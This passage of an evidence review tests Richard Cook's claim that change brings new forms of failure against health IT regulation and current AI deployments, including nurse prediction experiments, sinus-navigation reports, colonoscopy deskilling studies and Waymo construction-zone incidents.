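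Cook gave three reasons for putting the software in Class III. First, vendors and other supporters promoted it as essential to safe care, and the law puts a device in Class III if it is of "substantial importance in preventing impairment of human health". Second, it affects almost everything that happens in a hospital and would soon affect every patient in the country. Third, it had already injured and killed people. He added that "gag clauses" in some vendors' contracts restricted customers from discussing problems openly.

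His main example was an ultrasound report copied into a later entry in a patient's electronic record. Out of context, it appeared to show a recent failed pregnancy, so physicians performed a procedure to empty her womb. Four weeks later, another scan showed that she was 21 weeks pregnant, and she delivered a damaged fetus at 26 weeks. Software makes it very easy to reproduce an old result in a new place, though a clerk can also misfile a paper report. This single case supports the claim that such failures exist and shows how severe they can be.

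Cook also mocked hospitals that announced after every computer outage that no patient had been harmed. If that was true, he wrote, "the case for health IT must be weak indeed." This argument is incomplete, because staff can sometimes cover for a short outage by working harder, as they did when the drug cabinet froze. His stronger point was that there were no standards for judging how an outage had affected patients.

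The rest of the Institute of Medicine committee agreed with much of this. In the report's preface, the chair, Gail Warden, wrote that the information needed to assess safety objectively was not available. The committee gave its own example of a new kind of error, in which a physician picks "penicillamine" from a menu instead of the adjacent "penicillin". It wanted vendors to report deaths, serious injuries and unsafe conditions, and an independent federal body to investigate them. But it recommended FDA regulation only if the government found that these and other measures had not brought enough progress. Annual progress reports would begin in 2012, which left little time to test the measures against failures that Cook thought were rare and hard to recognise.

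Warden replied in the Institute of Medicine preface that Cook's dissent did not mention the FDA's capacity to do the job or the "very serious implications" for innovation. But Cook had written that the FDA would need more resources and new methods. He did not discuss the effect on innovation, but the committee had little evidence for its own concern. It found nothing definitive on how regulation would affect innovation in health software, and its members had mixed opinions.

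The committee's better argument was that software changes throughout its life, whereas the FDA's rules suited finished devices. The Veterans Affairs programmers, for example, were continually revising their bar-code software when Patterson and her colleagues wrote about it. If every significant revision had needed the FDA's strictest review, nurses might have waited longer for fixes for the faults Patterson had found.

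Congress largely rejected Cook's position in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which took most electronic health records out of the legal definition of a medical device. But the act did restrict gag clauses in certified vendors' contracts. The FDA still regulates some health software, such as programs that analyse medical images, and in January 2026 it relaxed its guidance on software that advises clinicians.

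## Does the claim hold for AI systems now being deployed?

Cook died a few months before ChatGPT came out, and he doesn't appear to have published anything about modern AI. Others have extended his ideas to it, mostly in passing. In *Complex Systems* (2024), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Hendrycks lists Cook's treatise among his references and warns that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects. In an earlier paper, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), he and Mantas Mazeika advise researchers to ask how various factors contributed to a failure instead of looking for one root cause. Cook makes the same argument in point 7. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, counts neural networks among the complex systems that Cook describes. But he takes Cook to mean that change increases the potential for failure, which is a stronger claim than Cook makes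 in point 14.

None of these writers tests point 14 on an AI system. David Woods, Cook's co-author on the heart surgery study, comes closer. In his slides for a December 2025 seminar, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) argues that software agents will misbehave as people give them more authority, and that more capable agents will do more damage when they do. This is a version of the severity claim, but the slides contain no count of failures to support it. Woods also helped run an experiment on nurses that bears directly on Cook's argument. Nobody seems to have applied point 14 to sinus surgery software, colonoscopy or driverless cars, so linking those cases to Cook is an inference.

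### Nurses and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and Woods recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an algorithm's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, notes highlighting the relevant data, both, or neither. Participants did well if they were more concerned about the patients who turned out to be emergencies than about the others.

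In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers report that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A loss of 100% seems to mean that participants' ratings no longer separated emergencies from other cases, and a larger loss seems to mean that they worried more about the wrong patients. The highlighted data made little difference. Rayo, quoted in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), says the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the notes had.

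The algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy on their own, and the nurses tended to follow its mistakes even in those cases. This is strong evidence for the existence claim, and better than the monitor study in one respect, because the researchers could compare performance with and without the algorithm.

The experiment also gives some support to the severity claim, since the worst predictions lowered participants' performance more than the best ones raised it. Whether such failures are rare depends on the algorithm. If every prediction were either as helpful as the best ones or as harmful as the worst, average performance would fall below the unaided level only when more than roughly 31% to 41% of predictions were harmful. Most hospitals would presumably reject such a tool if they knew how badly it performed. But average performance is a poor guide to harm, because one missed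 emergency can matter more than many slightly better ratings.

The participants were mostly students looking at records on a screen, and ten cases gave them little chance to learn the tool's weaknesses. Evidence from a working hospital is more encouraging. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), Gallo, Shieh and colleagues studied 9,938 patients at an academic medical centre that used an AI model to warn staff of deterioration. The intervention was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the risk of an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiopulmonary arrest. This counts against the net-harm claim. However, calls and transfers are partly staff decisions, so some of the fall may reflect changes in how staff responded.

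### Malfunction reports from sinus surgery

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, announced that the software would use machine learning to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, compared the reports the Food and Drug Administration received before and after this change.

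In the roughly three years before Acclarent added AI to its TruDi system, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the change, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of the cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system, its AI and the injuries.

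Integra is right that the counts can't prove cause. The reports are unconfirmed, they often lack detail, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. The Reuters article also doesn't give the number of operations surgeons performed with TruDi. Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but if surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the rate per operation hardly changed. Publicity about AI may also have made people more likely to report a problem.

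The alleged failure may not have been new. A navigation system without AI can also misplace an instrument, and the FDA had already received reports of seven malfunctions. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI creates new forms of failure. It shows how severe a navigation error could be, but not whether AI made such errors more frequent or more harmful. TruDi's makers were already subject to the reporting rules Cook wanted for hospital software, but the reports still leave the main question open.

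Reuters also cites researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale who linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. They found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests that AI devices reach hospitals with more undiscovered faults, but a recall may be for a harmless fault, and the figure doesn't measure the devices' benefits.

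### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works, and they usually help. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial from 2025, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without it. The effect on doctors' own skill is a separate question. Cook argues in his point 13 that human expertise in complex systems is constantly changing.

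Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the doctors performed colonoscopies with or without AI depending on the date. In colonoscopies without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

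In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of confirmed adenomas, so the rows below can be compared only by the changes within each row.

| | Before AI | AI on | AI off, after exposure |
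|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a real decline, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

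The Polish result may also have little to do with AI. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether busier doctors had hurried. Detection with the AI switched on was also lower than before its introduction, though that difference could be chance. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain this drop, but a loss of unaided skill would not obviously do so. However, the researchers still found a decline after adjusting for several patient characteristics, and the later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The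 use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), nevertheless warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

If the effect is real, it supports the existence claim, since a doctor who has come to rely on AI can fail in a new way when it is unavailable. The evidence is still thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, identifies the Polish study as the only direct evidence of such deskilling among clinicians. The Danish trial counts against net harm, but Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials of this kind may exaggerate the benefit of AI. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, the unaided patients in a trial get worse care than they would have had before AI arrived.

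### Waymo's cars in construction zones

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several American cities. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. This is the strongest evidence against net harm in any of the four cases. It also counts against the severity claim for ordinary crashes, because the reduction was larger for serious crashes than for injury crashes as a whole.

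The cars have nevertheless failed in ways that look like Cook's point 14. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs into closed freeway construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. In June Waymo recalled nearly its whole fleet to fix the software, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). According to the federal safety report quoted in McLaughlin's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Cars Drive Into Construction Zones* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the zones or was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". A function meant to prevent one kind of accident may therefore have increased the risk of a different kind.

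Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a car tried to drive around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Sataua reports that the ban will last until Waymo can show regulators that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

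Human drivers also enter roadworks by mistake, but seven would seldom do so on the same day for the same reason unless the signs were misleading. The shared mistake is good evidence that automation creates new forms of failure. Nobody was hurt, so the claim that these failures are severe rests on what could have happened, such as a car hitting a road crew.

Waymo's safety record also has limits. The company only began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on slower streets. The distance is also too short to measure deaths well. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three over the same distance. Still, California's ban applied to freeways and isn't evidence that the cars are more dangerous than people overall.

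### How AI differs from Cook's devices

Developers update many AI systems far more often than hospitals replaced their monitors. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's constant changes make its record hard to interpret, because the current cars may differ from the ones that drove many of the miles in that record. This is the fifth step of Cook's argument, in which new changes come before the rare accidents do. Frequent updates also let a company remove a fault quickly. Morey, Rayo and Woods warn that a patch can introduce new vulnerabilities, which is surely true of some patches, but they don't estimate how many.

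A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because the world around it changes. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, a 2026 review, describes research on four clinical AI systems whose predicted probabilities became inaccurate sooner than their ranking of patients. Such a model still puts the sickest patients at the top of the list, but when it gives a risk of 20%, the true risk may be 30%. A hospital that checks only the ranking would not notice this error, so it becomes a latent failure.

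Every copy of an AI model has the same flaws. Cook's infusion controllers also shared any flaws in their design, but staff set up each one separately, so a setup mistake at one bedside did not spread to the next. Shared flaws matter most when one AI system checks another. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that layers of protection work well only if they tend to fail at different times. If two checks each miss one dangerous case in 100 and their errors are independent, both miss about one in 10,000. If they miss the same cases, the second check adds nothing, and one in 100 still gets through.

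But a shared design also has a large advantage, because an operator can collect failures from every copy and correct them all by updating every copy at once. By contrast, British Airways' training against the descent error did nothing for other airlines. Waymo restricted its cars the day after the April incidents in Phoenix and could change the software across its fleet, but its cars still entered a closure in November, so pooling failures did not guarantee that the company would fix them. Pooling also works only if people recognise the failures and trace them to the right cause, which was not possible with the TruDi reports.

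Current AI agents challenge Cook's point 12, that human practitioners are the adaptable element of complex systems. The heart monitor could not adapt, so physicians had to work around it, but these agents can change their plans when a step fails, and they don't get tired. When the hospital's drug cabinet froze, staff had to search for the drugs. An agent with access to the stock records might have found them sooner, if the computers holding those records had been working.

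Woods replies, following the mathematician Norbert Wiener, that automated agents are literal-minded. An agent does what would be right if the world matched its model, and it may be unable to detect that the world doesn't match. His slides cite Rayo and colleagues' reanalysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, in which pilots were central to recovery because they reconfigured the automation. In some cases one automated system had compensated for another's misbehaviour and brought the aircraft into an unusual state that was harder to recover from. This resembles brittle tailoring, although here a machine adapted rather than a person.

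This evidence is less decisive than it looks. A collection of incidents leaves out the flights on which automation handled a problem without anyone noticing, and older aircraft systems are a poor guide to what current agents can do. People are also an unreliable backup, since the nurses did not consistently recognise wrong predictions. Point 12 probably no longer holds if it means that only people can adapt. But an AI that adapts keeps changing, so by Cook's reasoning its operators should expect new failures even when nobody has installed anything.

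### What a deployer can do

No trial has shown that the following steps reduce harm, but each responds to a problem that researchers actually met.

An organisation should observe the work both before and after it introduces AI. The Polish researchers could not separate the effect of AI from a heavier workload, partly because nobody had recorded how long doctors spent on each inspection. A few months of such records would have helped. Comparison with a similar unit that carries on without the system, as in Poon's bar-code study, would help more.

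It should also test the system when people are busiest. The heart monitor and the infusion controllers both caused the most trouble at the busiest points of an operation, so a demonstration at a quiet time would have missed it. The nurse experiment suggests including cases in which the AI is badly wrong and reporting them separately, because a good average can hide them. Morey, Rayo and Woods admit that tests like theirs are slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, so they make the most sense where a mistake could kill someone.

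Someone should record workarounds and ask why people need them before trying to stop them. The nurses who bypassed the bar-code check, for example, did so because the proper method was slow and woke patients. With AI, the workaround may be to accept every prediction without reading the data, or to stop looking at the predictions at all. These habits may not show up in a count of errors until the AI is wrong.

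Staff need to rehearse working without the system. The hospital with the frozen drug cabinet had counted on its crash cart, which was an inadequate backup. If the Polish result is right, people may also perform worst without AI during the period when they use it regularly. When rehearsals involve real patients, care can suffer, since the Danish doctors found fewer adenomas with the AI off. Recorded cases or a simulator would avoid that problem, though it is unclear how well they preserve the skill.

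Finally, a deployer should limit how much changes at once. Poland's screening programme stopped within weeks of the AI's arrival, and the drug cabinets froze while the hospital was still recovering from a troubled records-system upgrade. A company can release an update to a small part of its fleet first, which makes the effect easier to measure and keeps a new flaw out of most copies. Urgent safety fixes are an exception, and Waymo was right to restrict its cars the day after the Phoenix incidents, even though the restriction made its safety record harder to interpret.
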